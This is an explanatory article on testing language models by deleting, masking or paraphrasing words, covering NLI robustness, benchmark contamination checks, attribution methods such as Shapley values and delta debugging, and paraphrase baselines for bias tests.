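| Change to the items | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nouns | 70 | 19 |
| Delete verbs | 79 | 49 |
| Delete adjectives | 82 | 72 |
| Delete adverbs | 77 | 83 |
| Delete numbers | 98 | 71 |
| Delete determiners | 92 | 91 |
| Keep only nouns and verbs | 38 | 8 |
| Shuffle all words | 52 | 2 |
| Remove the premise | 39 | 30 |

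When nouns were deleted, all seven models that answered directly had a higher R on MNLI (36 to 70) than on ANLI (14 to 29). RoBERTa, which was trained on the task, had an R of 72 on MNLI and 24 on ANLI. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest R on MNLI, but its answer probabilities were unavailable, so its R was calculated from raw answers. The DeepSeek result shows how much this method can understate what a model retains.

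Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 7B had an R of 68 on MNLI, almost the same as OLMo 3 32B. OLMo 3 32B did no better on noun-less MNLI with five noun-less examples in the prompt than with five ordinary ones. But RoBERTa's score on noun-less pairs rose from 72.8% to 77.7% after training on noun-less data.

Besides lacking obvious cues, ANLI has much longer premises than MNLI, so deleting the nouns removes about 28 words per pair in ANLI's first round, compared with about eight in MNLI. Many of ANLI's hypotheses also seem to depend on numbers, which hardly matter in MNLI. A model's score could therefore fall more on ANLI simply because each item loses more information. ANLI still has some usable cues, since OLMo 3 32B kept 30% of its above-chance performance without any premise.

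Adverbs are an exception. Deleting them reduced the performance of all four open models more on MNLI than on ANLI. That would make sense if "not" and "never" are stronger clues to the label in MNLI.

### Memory or shortcuts?

MNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so models may recognize its items even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this explanation against the alternative that the remaining words still contain cues to the label. If models rely on memory, then after deletion they should label items from their training data more accurately than other items. If they are using cues instead, the items they still label correctly should be ones that a model can label from the hypothesis alone, and accuracy on those items should no longer be higher than on others once the cue words are removed.

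The team looked for three signs that a model had been exposed to a benchmark. One was whether Qwen3.8-27B could fill in a masked word from an item. It restored the exact word in 56.3% of MNLI items, but often the word also appeared in the item's other sentence, where the model could copy it. When the team masked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 29.0%, and it was about as high on ANLI.

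Another sign was the likelihood of an item's rarest words. A text that a model has never seen usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very surprising, and a familiar text contains fewer. The score they used, Min-K%++, looks at the least likely tokens. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets out, it first adjusts each token's log-probability for what is normal at that position:

(log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ)/σ.

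Here p is the probability of token x_t given the text before it, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the tokens the model could have produced at that position. A higher score suggests that the model has seen the text before. OLMo 3 32B scored −1.07 and −1.03 on ANLI's first two rounds and −1.88 on MNLI, so by this measure it had more exposure to ANLI, the benchmark on which it was less robust.

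Such scores are weak evidence. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports an average AUC of 0.72, meaning that a text from the training data scored higher than one from outside it 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three statistical methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a dataset, and these gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases.

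The most direct sign is an exact match in the training data. The team took two 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive tokens) from each premise and hypothesis and searched for them in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of those in MNLI. The premises in these ANLI rounds come from Wikipedia, which also explains the likelihood scores. The search rarely found the hypotheses, which people wrote specially for the benchmarks. It found 18 of the 448 MNLI hypotheses that were long enough to check.

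Checking only two short samples per text can miss a partial copy. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches more thoroughly. It checks a 50-character string starting at every word and counts an entry as "dirty" if at least 80% of these strings occur in the corpus. Exact searches like this one still miss paraphrased items.

Finally, the team compared items whose premises they had found with the rest. They made 80 comparisons across the four open models, MNLI, the three ANLI rounds and five kinds of change. Seven differences, some positive and some negative, were statistically significant at the 95% level, and about four would be expected by chance. The average difference was less than a point.

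This is good evidence that familiarity with the source text doesn't protect a model from the effects of deleting words. It is weaker evidence about memorized answers, because a model that has read a Wikipedia passage has not necessarily seen the hypothesis or its label. Too few hypotheses appeared in the data for a separate comparison. Results on RTE, another inference benchmark in GLUE, are a further reason to doubt the memory explanation. RTE has been public for longer than MNLI, but the four open models had an R of only 29 to 40 on it when nouns were deleted.

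### Items solvable from the hypothesis

To test for shortcuts, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier, which labeled 54.3% of MNLI correctly. They called those items easy and the rest hard, then measured how much accuracy fell on each group.

OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, 10.2 fewer when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 fewer without the premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, though Qwen's gap without nouns was only 2.0 points. These three models had kept more of their score on MNLI than the others.

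When the team kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and the easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more in these three models. The shortcut explanation predicts this result because the change deletes function words, including "not" and "no", which are among MNLI's strongest cues to a contradiction.

However, the reversal is in how much accuracy fell, and accuracy started higher on the easy items. In their original form, OLMo 3 32B got 93.6% of the easy items and 87.4% of the hard ones right. The deletion lowered its accuracy by up to 4.4 points more on the easy items, which removed most of the gap, but it was still slightly more accurate on them.

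Part of the loss can also come from labels that the deletion has made wrong. Deleting "not" from the hypothesis "the shop is not open" reverses its meaning. A model may then correctly predict entailment, but the original answer key still labels the pair a contradiction. A model that uses "not" as a cue and a model that interprets its meaning would both lose points.

### Pairs that no model had seen

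The team created new items to rule out memorization. They took premises from Wikipedia text dated after September 1, 2026, and dropped any that shared a 13-gram with OLMo's training data. Two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they were given MNLI's annotator instructions and examples from MNLI. For the cue-free style, their instructions prohibited well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

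Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. The team kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. This left 368 pairs: 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article. The hypothesis-only classifier, still trained on MNLI, labeled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly and 41.9% of the cue-free ones.

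The next table shows R without nouns for the old benchmarks and the new items.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw accuracy) | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
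| Grok 4.7 (raw accuracy) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones, and at least as much as on MNLI itself. None of the models could have memorized these pairs, so memory isn't needed to explain the robustness. Among the MNLI-style pairs, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on those the classifier could solve from the hypothesis than on the others, a statistically significant difference for seven of the eight models.

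With so few items, the gap between the two styles has a standard error of roughly eight points for a single model. Qwen's gap of 25 points is therefore unlikely to be luck, but DeepSeek's gap of four easily could be. All eight gaps point the same way, which is reassuring, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results because the models answered the same pairs. The styles also differ in ways other than cues; for example, cue-free hypotheses are longer.

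With only nouns and verbs left, the order was reversed. The seven models that took this test had an R of 42 to 59 on the MNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74 on the cue-free ones. Changed meanings might again explain much of this, because the deletion removes negation words. About 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word, while no cue-free contradiction does. If a third of the 168 MNLI-style pairs are contradictions, about 22 pairs are contradictions with a negation word. A model that got all 22 wrong would have its R lowered by up to 20 points, and the gaps between the two sets ranged from 12 to 26 points. The noun deletions are better evidence for shortcuts because they leave negation in place.

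The new pairs don't rule out every kind of exposure. A model may have been trained on MNLI's training pairs and learned from them how the annotators tended to write. It would then use the same cues on new pairs in that style without remembering any particular item. RoBERTa was trained on those pairs, and it was the most robust system on MNLI.

### Results that don't fit

On MNLI itself, the hosted models didn't show the expected difference between easy and hard items. With nouns deleted, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. DeepSeek did better on easy items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. Muse Glimmer, which has public weights, showed the expected difference for only some of the changes.

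The team has no firm explanation. These models may have memorized parts of MNLI, which nobody outside the companies can check. They may also use cues that a classifier reading only the hypothesis can't detect, such as words that appear in both sentences. The team also used only 2,000 MNLI items for the hosted models, and 400 for Grok, so small differences would be hard to see. Most of these models did show the pattern on the new pairs, so they can evidently use such cues, but it is unclear how much they do so on MNLI.

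Grok 4.7 also departs from the main result. It did better on the original ANLI items than on MNLI (77.9% against 71.8%), and with nouns deleted its R was 38 on ANLI and 43 on MNLI. Perhaps it can work out more from the remaining words because it reasons before answering. This is only a guess, since it rests on raw answers from one model and a small sample. The possibility matters because people often let strong models reason first, which the other seven models did not do.

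### When the model already knows the answer

A model's score can also stay high after words are deleted because the model doesn't need the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a comparison on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question, and changed only the passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better on recent test sets than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions seemed to offer no useful cue.

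The five models in the comparison had an R of 88 to 98 without nouns and 83 to 96 with only nouns and verbs. They also kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence. The team used AUC for these figures because the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was damaged. The team found no sign of memorized questions, and the most likely explanation is that the models knew the biomedical facts.

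Chance is a poor zero point for R on such a benchmark. GPT-4o kept 98% of its performance without nouns, but it kept 89% with no evidence, so most of the 98% does not measure how it reads damaged text. To isolate the contribution of the passages, the team also calculated R with the no-evidence score as zero. With only nouns and verbs left, the passages kept 51% to 73% of their contribution for four of the models. GPT-4o's figure was 23%, with an interval from −14% to 50%, because the intact passages had added so little to its score.

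### Does surviving deletion rule out understanding?

The 2022 study concluded that high performance on most GLUE tasks doesn't require understanding the sentences. The newer results support this conclusion for MNLI. OLMo 3 32B reaches 73.3% on pairs without nouns, so a score in that range on the full pairs would be poor evidence that a model compares the meanings of the two sentences.

OLMo may still understand the full pairs, because a model can rely on cues when the nouns are missing and still use the nouns when they are present, just as RoBERTa used the premise in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free pairs, so they can evidently draw simple inferences without the best-known cues, although the volunteers' checks had probably removed the hardest pairs.

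A large drop in score after words are deleted doesn't prove that a model understands the text. Suppose a program answers "entailment" whenever the same nouns appear in both sentences. Deleting the nouns would sharply lower its score, and a researcher who saw only that drop might conclude that the program had relied on the sentences' meaning.

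## Tracing one answer to particular words

Deleting all the nouns from a benchmark shows how much the average score depends on nouns, but it doesn't explain any particular answer. When a model gets an item wrong, a researcher may want to know which words led to the error. An error that depends on one misleading word is weaker evidence of a missing capability than one that persists however the question is worded.

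Suppose a model answers 32 to this problem: "Ana and Ben share 20 marbles altogether. Ana has 12. What is Ben's total?" The correct answer is 8. Perhaps the model added the numbers because "altogether" and "total" often appear in addition problems.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to check is leave-one-out deletion:

1. Ask the model the intact question and record its answer.
2. Delete one word, ask the altered question in a new conversation, and record the answer.
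3. Put the word back and do the same with every other word.
4. Rank the words by how much each deletion changed the output.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the size of the change as d(M(x), M(x∖x̃)), where M is the model, x is the input, x̃ is the deleted part, and d measures the difference between two outputs. A researcher who sees only text can set d to 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher who has answer probabilities can set d to the drop in the probability of the original answer.

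Deleting each word of a 60-word question in turn takes 60 runs, plus one run of the original. Deleting every pair of words takes another 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 runs. Testing every subset of the words requires 2⁶⁰ runs, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take 37 million years at a thousand runs per second.

Collecting 100 answers per version to average out the model's randomness takes 6,100 requests for the single deletions alone. If none of the 60 words had any effect, about three would still appear to matter at the usual 5% significance level.

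Leave-one-out deletion also fails when the effect of one word depends on another. The marble problem has two suspicious words, and the model might add the numbers when either word is present or only when both are.

| Cue words left in the problem | Answer if either cue is enough | Answer if both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 32 | 32 |
| Only "altogether" | 32 | 8 |
| Only "total" | 32 | 8 |
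| Neither | 8 | 8 |

If either cue alone is enough to cause the error, deleting one leaves the answer wrong, so both words score 0 and the researcher wrongly concludes that neither matters. If the error requires both cues, deleting either one corrects the answer, so each word scores 1 and the scores add up to 2 for a single error. Deleting words in pairs would reveal the two redundant cues, but not a set of three.

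### Dividing the credit

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a question, researchers treat the n words as the team and let v(S) be the probability that the model gives the answer under study when it sees only the words in S. The Shapley value of word i is the average change in v when that word joins the others, taken over every order in which the words could arrive:

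φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i.

If the rest of the marble problem stays fixed, the two cues can arrive in only two orders. The value of "altogether" is therefore

½[v(altogether) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(total)].

If either cue is enough, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If both are needed, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. "Total" also gets ½ in each case, so the credits add up to 1, the full effect of the two words. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always divides up the full effect, gives equal credit to interchangeable members, gives none to a member who never makes a difference, and, when two games are combined, gives each member the sum of their credits from the separate games.

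The scores are the same whether the cues are redundant or jointly necessary. Someone repairing the question needs to know which is true, because removing one cue is enough only if the model needs both.

Computing exact Shapley values for 60 words requires running the model on all 2⁶⁰ subsets, so researchers estimate them from a sample. A popular method, KernelSHAP, runs the model on random subsets and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) pairs each random subset with its complement, the words left out, to make the estimates less noisy. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses a simpler score, the average output over sampled subsets that include a feature minus the average over those that don't. The paper calls this score a proxy because the exact formula weights the subsets differently.

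Another approach is to choose subsets of words based on grammar. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) describes SyntaxShap, a 2024 method that limits the subsets according to which words depend on each other. This gives more coherent explanations but typically requires a separate parser to find those dependencies.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested how stable KernelSHAP scores are. Scores from 512 subsets had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a reference based on 1,024, which is fairly stable, but the test covered only ten inputs.

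Evidence is mixed on whether subset methods beat leave-one-out deletion. In the same paper, they did so in every setting tried with one small model, using tests that remove or keep the top-ranked words and measure the change in output. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found the reverse on film reviews. They had another model rewrite each review, starting with the words that each method ranked highest, and measured what share had to be rewritten before a classifier's label changed. With a classifier trained for the task, the average share was 33% to 37% for leave-one-out rankings and 44% to 46% for both KernelSHAP and random rankings. The models and tests differ, and KernelSHAP improves with more samples, but its extra computation doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

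### Shrinking the question

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) introduced input reduction. This method repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least to the model's answer, and stops when any further deletion would change that answer.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" (Feng et al., 2018) removed words from questions for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In its best-known example, a model reads a passage and answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model gave the same answer when the only word left of the question was "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in that dataset, SQuAD, shrank from about eleven words to about two on average, and people could rarely make sense of what was left.

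In the marble problem, input reduction would distinguish the two cases that Shapley values can't. Both cues remain if both are needed, but if either is enough, only one remains, and the order of deletion determines which. For a 60-word question, trying the deletion of each remaining word at every step takes at most 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs.

As with partial-input tests, an answer that stays the same after words are removed doesn't show that the model ignored those words when they were present. The Tesla passage may have contained one obvious answer, which the model gave when the question no longer helped. Multiple-choice items have the same problem, because a model that defaults to B when it can't determine the answer will keep choosing B until no words are left. A specific wrong number such as 32 is less likely to be a default.

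### Comparing a failure with a success

Delta debugging comes from software engineering. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, start with an input that makes a program fail and a similar one that doesn't. They repeatedly test inputs between the two until only a small difference separates failure from success.

Suppose the model correctly answers 8 to this version: "Ana and Ben share 20 marbles between them. Ana has 12. How many does Ben have?" It differs from the failing version in two places. The researcher takes the failing version and changes only "altogether" to "between them". If the model still answers 32, the edited version differs from the successful one only in its last sentence. If the model now answers 8, the edited version differs from the failing one only in the words that replaced "altogether". Either way, the researcher has two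 questions that differ in one place, and the model answers only one of them correctly.

If two versions differ in 64 places and only one of those differences matters, repeatedly halving the set finds it in six steps. If the failure depends on several differences together, the search takes longer, because the failure may not appear with either half alone. The search also stops after finding one cause, so if either cue in the marble problem were enough to cause the failure, it would identify the last sentence and miss "altogether".

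Each step needs several runs if the model's answers vary. Zeller and Hildebrandt also allow for tests with an unresolved outcome, which a language model might produce by asking what the question means.

### Words that models call irrelevant

The words that leave-one-out deletion identifies sometimes seem to have nothing to do with the problem. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, tested whether models recognize the influence of such words. Four open-weight models, two from the Qwen-3.5 family and two from Gemma-3, reasoned through questions step by step. The team deleted one earlier word of the reasoning at a time and compared the probabilities of the next token, P with the word and Q without it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

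JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over tokens drawn from P. It is 0 if the deletion leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as P and M become more different.

Most deletions had little effect, but a few words had a large one, even from far back in the text, so the effect did not fade steadily with distance. In one example, deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%. "Complete" and "significant" had been close before the deletion, so this drop was enough to make "significant", at 12.1%, the most likely next word.

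Whenever deleting a word changed the predicted word, the team asked the same model whether that deletion would change its prediction. The Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of these deleted words, depending on the model and benchmark, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. The team also deleted words from the original prompt and measured the effect on the probability of the whole response. The models labeled between 9.1% and 68.0% of the words with a substantial effect as irrelevant. The instructions encouraged this by describing words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler.

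These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of self-knowledge because they cover only words that changed the output. A model that answered "no" for every word would be wrong every time on this sample, even though that answer would be right for most words in an ordinary text. A wrong answer can also be a sensible judgment about meaning. Three members of the team reviewed 150 words that one model had wrongly answered it could do without, and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning.

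Jiang and colleagues then used these judgments to improve accuracy. They ranked the prompt's words by their influence on the response, took the most influential word that the model had labeled irrelevant, suppressed it inside the model, and generated the answer again. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, improved from 72.3% to 81.2% accuracy on GSM8K. Average gains over five benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 points across the four models.

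Suppressing the most influential word, whether or not the model had labeled it irrelevant, lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's GSM8K accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word is often a number needed to solve the problem. Suppressing a fixed list of function words instead raised accuracy to 75.8%, so this cruder edit achieved part of the main method's gain. The main method's gain fell from 8.9 points to 5.5 in a repeat with random sampling on 300 questions. Qwen-3.5-4B did slightly better when GPT-5.6 or a Gemini model labeled the irrelevant words than when it labeled them itself.

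On the GSM8K questions where the team suppressed a word, 13.5% of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers changed from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. Some of its original errors therefore didn't come from a fixed inability to solve the problem. Attributing each change to the suppressed word would also require knowing how often a harmless rewording changes the answer.

### Influences that an explanation leaves out

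A model's explanation of its answer can also omit something that influenced it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it switched to the other candidate. Its explanations mentioned skills and often age, but never gave gender as a reason.

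Deleting single words could easily miss this influence, because the description of the female candidate includes both "woman" and "she", and either word reveals her gender. Luo and colleagues therefore remove whole concepts. A second model lists the concepts in the question and checks which ones appear in the explanation as reasons for the answer. It then rewrites the question without the concepts that don't, and the original model answers the new version in a fresh conversation.

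They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. For each concept, they measured how much changing it altered the model's answers and how often the explanations credited it. The correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of this improvement is built into the method, since a hint that is no longer in the question can't influence the answer.

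Results were weaker on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit social biases. For Gemma-4-12B, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. For Qwen3.5-9B, it hardly changed. The concepts credited in Qwen's explanations varied from run to run, so the procedure removed different ones each time. Concepts can also depend on each other, and removing one may change the meaning of what remains.

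Luo and colleagues designed the procedure to make answers match their explanations, but it can also help diagnose errors. If removing the uncredited concepts corrects a wrong answer, one of them probably contributed to the error. A researcher can then put them back one at a time to find out which.

Training might make models better at reporting such influences. Li and colleagues trained models to predict whether deleting part of an input, such as a hint, would change a target model's answer, and what the new answer would be. Copies of the target model generally learned to do this better than other models did. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, but often needs training before it can describe them accurately.

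### What an outsider can run

A researcher who sees only a model's text can delete words and count changed answers, or use delta debugging. Input reduction also works if the researcher tries the words in a fixed or random order. The original version used the model's gradients to choose each deletion. Luo and colleagues' procedure requires only text and a second model. KernelSHAP can work with answers coded as 0 or 1, but both KernelSHAP and leave-one-out deletion are much more sensitive when answer probabilities are available.

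Outsiders can't use most of Jiang and colleagues' method. Calculating the divergence requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens after an edited version of the model's own reasoning. Measuring a word's influence on a whole response requires the probability of every token in a fixed text, so an interface that returns probabilities only for newly written replies is not enough. Suppressing a word requires running the model yourself, because you have to zero the word's entries in the key-value cache, which stores what the model has computed about earlier tokens. Only the question about whether a word matters can be asked through an ordinary chat window.

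An outsider could delete the word from the prompt instead. Jiang and colleagues decided against this when generating the new answer, because deletion changes the question and shifts the position of every later word. But they did use deletion to find influential words. When they used suppression for that step too, it selected the same word as deletion on at least 90% of the GSM8K questions for the two models they checked.

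Other methods trace an output back through the model's gradients or its attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that commercial interfaces provide neither, and that attention is often a poor guide to how the model produced its output.

### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

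The main objection to all the deletion methods is that deleting a word from a question not only removes information but can also leave a sentence unlike the model's usual input. If the answer then changes, the cause could be the missing word or the broken grammar.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unusual such text is for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. In each film review, they altered the 10% to 50% of tokens that a method ranked most important. They called the result unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original reviews. The table gives the share of unnatural texts for the version trained to follow instructions.

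| What happened to the important words | Words chosen by leave-one-out | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Replaced with an unknown-word marker | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Rewritten by another model (three tried) | 1.3% to 10.9% | 1.7% to 6.4% |

For the version trained specifically to classify reviews, none of these figures was above 2.3%. Benchmarks usually test general-purpose models, so the objection is more serious for those models than for the older classifiers on which researchers developed many of these methods.

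The effect of deleting words also depends on how much text is missing. Leave-one-out deletion removes one word in 60, and the rest of the question usually remains readable. Shapley estimates include many subsets with half the words missing. An answer that stays the same is easier to interpret than one that changes, because the broken grammar evidently didn't disrupt it.

Replacing a word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position and shows that something is missing. Deleting the word would bring together words that were never neighbors, and an unrelated substitute could introduce new associations. *LEX-EC* (2026), which studies how models infer personality from text, uses an underscore as its placeholder. The choice of placeholder matters because language models that write from left to right have usually never seen a special mask marker in training. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions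 of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, replacing top-ranked words with such a marker changed the model's output less than deleting them did (0.598 against 0.664 on one measure).

Substituting words keeps the text natural but adds new information. Mihaila and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps in a sentence, half the time with words meant to preserve a classifier's prediction and half the time with words meant to reverse it. If "terrible" becomes "great" and the prediction changes, the new word may have contributed as much to the change as the loss of the old one.

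They compared their word rankings with the words that human annotators considered important, using AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. On SST-2, which contains film reviews, their method scored 0.681, 34% higher than LIME, a standard method based on random deletions. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, it scored 0.598, which they report as 135% higher than LIME. That implies LIME scored about 0.25, so reversing its ranking would have given about 0.75, higher than the new method's score. A result so far below chance may be due more to the sign of LIME's scores than to the broken text its deletions produce.

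Agreement with people is also the wrong standard for judging which words a model used, because a model may rely on words that no person would choose. For this reason, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoided datasets in which people had labeled the important words.

With only one wrong answer to study, a researcher can try all three kinds of change. If the model answers 8 when "altogether" is deleted, replaced with an underscore, or replaced with "between them", broken grammar is an unlikely explanation. If only the deletion changes the answer, broken grammar remains plausible.

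## Telling the effect of a word from the effect of any edit

Suppose the model that answered 32 to the marble problem answers 8 whether a researcher deletes, masks or replaces "altogether". Broken grammar then probably doesn't explain the change, but the word may still have had nothing to do with the error. The model might also answer 8 if the researcher kept "altogether" and changed "marbles" to "beads", or it might answer 8 in a third of all runs on the original problem.

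An edit that removes a cue or changes a fact also changes the wording, so a different answer could come from the missing cue or changed fact, the new wording, or randomness in the model. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know how often the answer changes after a rewording that keeps the meaning (the paraphrase baseline) and how often it changes when the text stays the same (a repeat-run control).

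### Swapping a patient's gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much the paraphrase baseline can matter. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out any for which the patient's gender is clinically relevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. It changed its answer to almost as many, 14.1%, when they instead had another model reword one sentence of each question without changing its meaning. Without that baseline, the first figure would look like gender bias in about one question out of seven.

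That is about 137 changed answers against 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.272). The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, so the true effect of gender could be zero, or it could raise the rate of changed answers by as much as three points. The experiment does show that gender can't account for the whole 14.9%.

Yang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of causal inference. There are many ways to write that a patient is a woman, and each changes the vocabulary and sentence structure differently. An experiment on "gender" has a single well-defined effect only if all these versions would give the same result, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. This condition often fails for language models. The paraphrase works a little like a placebo in a drug trial, where the comparison group also swallows a pill.

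An appendix to the paper reports a different result for a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a statistically significant difference of about 13 questions (p = 0.038). The larger model seems to respond to gender, although a rewording would have produced most of the 7.4% anyway. The smaller model's result therefore doesn't prove that models ignore a patient's gender.

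### Matching the size of the edit

Rewording more of a text changes more answers. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could manage their condition at home, then paraphrased between 5% and 60% of the tokens in each description. The share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%. If a gender swap alters 3% of the tokens and the paraphrase it is compared with alters 20%, the comparison can hide a real effect of gender. It can also show an effect that doesn't exist if the swap alters more tokens than the paraphrase.

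They therefore match the two edits in size:

1. Measure what share of the tokens the targeted edit changes.
2. Ask a language model to reword the original text, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share.
3. Measure the result and ask again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, keep the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target.

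In one description, a 28-year-old woman's arms hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of the description's 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

This works well for small edits. Of 157 edits that changed at most 5% of the tokens, 153 had a paraphrase within the tolerance. Of 196 edits that changed more than 20%, only 43 did, and the paraphrases for the rest all changed too little. This makes the targeted edit look more powerful than it is, so positive findings about large edits need more caution than negative ones.

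Paraphrases can also cause the opposite error. If they change the meaning, the baseline is too high and the comparison will miss some real effects. A doctor might read something into the difference between "somewhat" and "fairly", and larger rewordings can shift the emphasis of a whole case.

### Testing the difference

For each question, Yang and colleagues calculate how far the targeted edit moved the model's output and subtract how far the paraphrase moved it:

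Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″).

Here pᵢ is the original question, pᵢ′ the version with the targeted edit, pᵢ″ the paraphrase, and d the distance between the model's answer probabilities on two versions. A paired t-test checks whether the average of Δᵢ is further above zero than chance would explain. On some questions the model's probabilities are split between answers, so any edit changes them a lot. Subtracting within each question removes much of that variation.

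For d, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jiang and colleagues used to measure the effect of deleting a word, or the related KL divergence. Unlike the flip rate (the share of answers that change), both detect shifts in probability too small to change an answer. In simulations, the divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while flip rates detected them barely more often than the test's 5% false-alarm rate. The gap was widest when the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, since almost no answer was close enough to the boundary to flip.

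An evaluator who sees only a model's text output has to rely on flip rates and more questions. If the true difference on MedQA were 0.8 points, the evaluator would need roughly 15,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Which effects survived

Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The reanalysis used two Llama 3.1 models, three yes/no questions about each patient's care, and four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as "really" and exclamations. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests.

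After a correction for the number of tests, five results remained significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. These five come from different measures applied to just two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, so they are not five separate findings. The colorful-language edits also typically changed more than half as many tokens as the description contained, so their paraphrases sometimes changed too few tokens to match. The gender edits had no significant effect, and 98% of their paraphrases were well matched, but with only 100 descriptions the tests could have missed a small effect.

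A cruder baseline would have made the effect of colorful language look larger. Colorful language flipped the smaller model's answers about managing at home 17 points more often than the matched paraphrase did, but 26 points more often than an added sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment."

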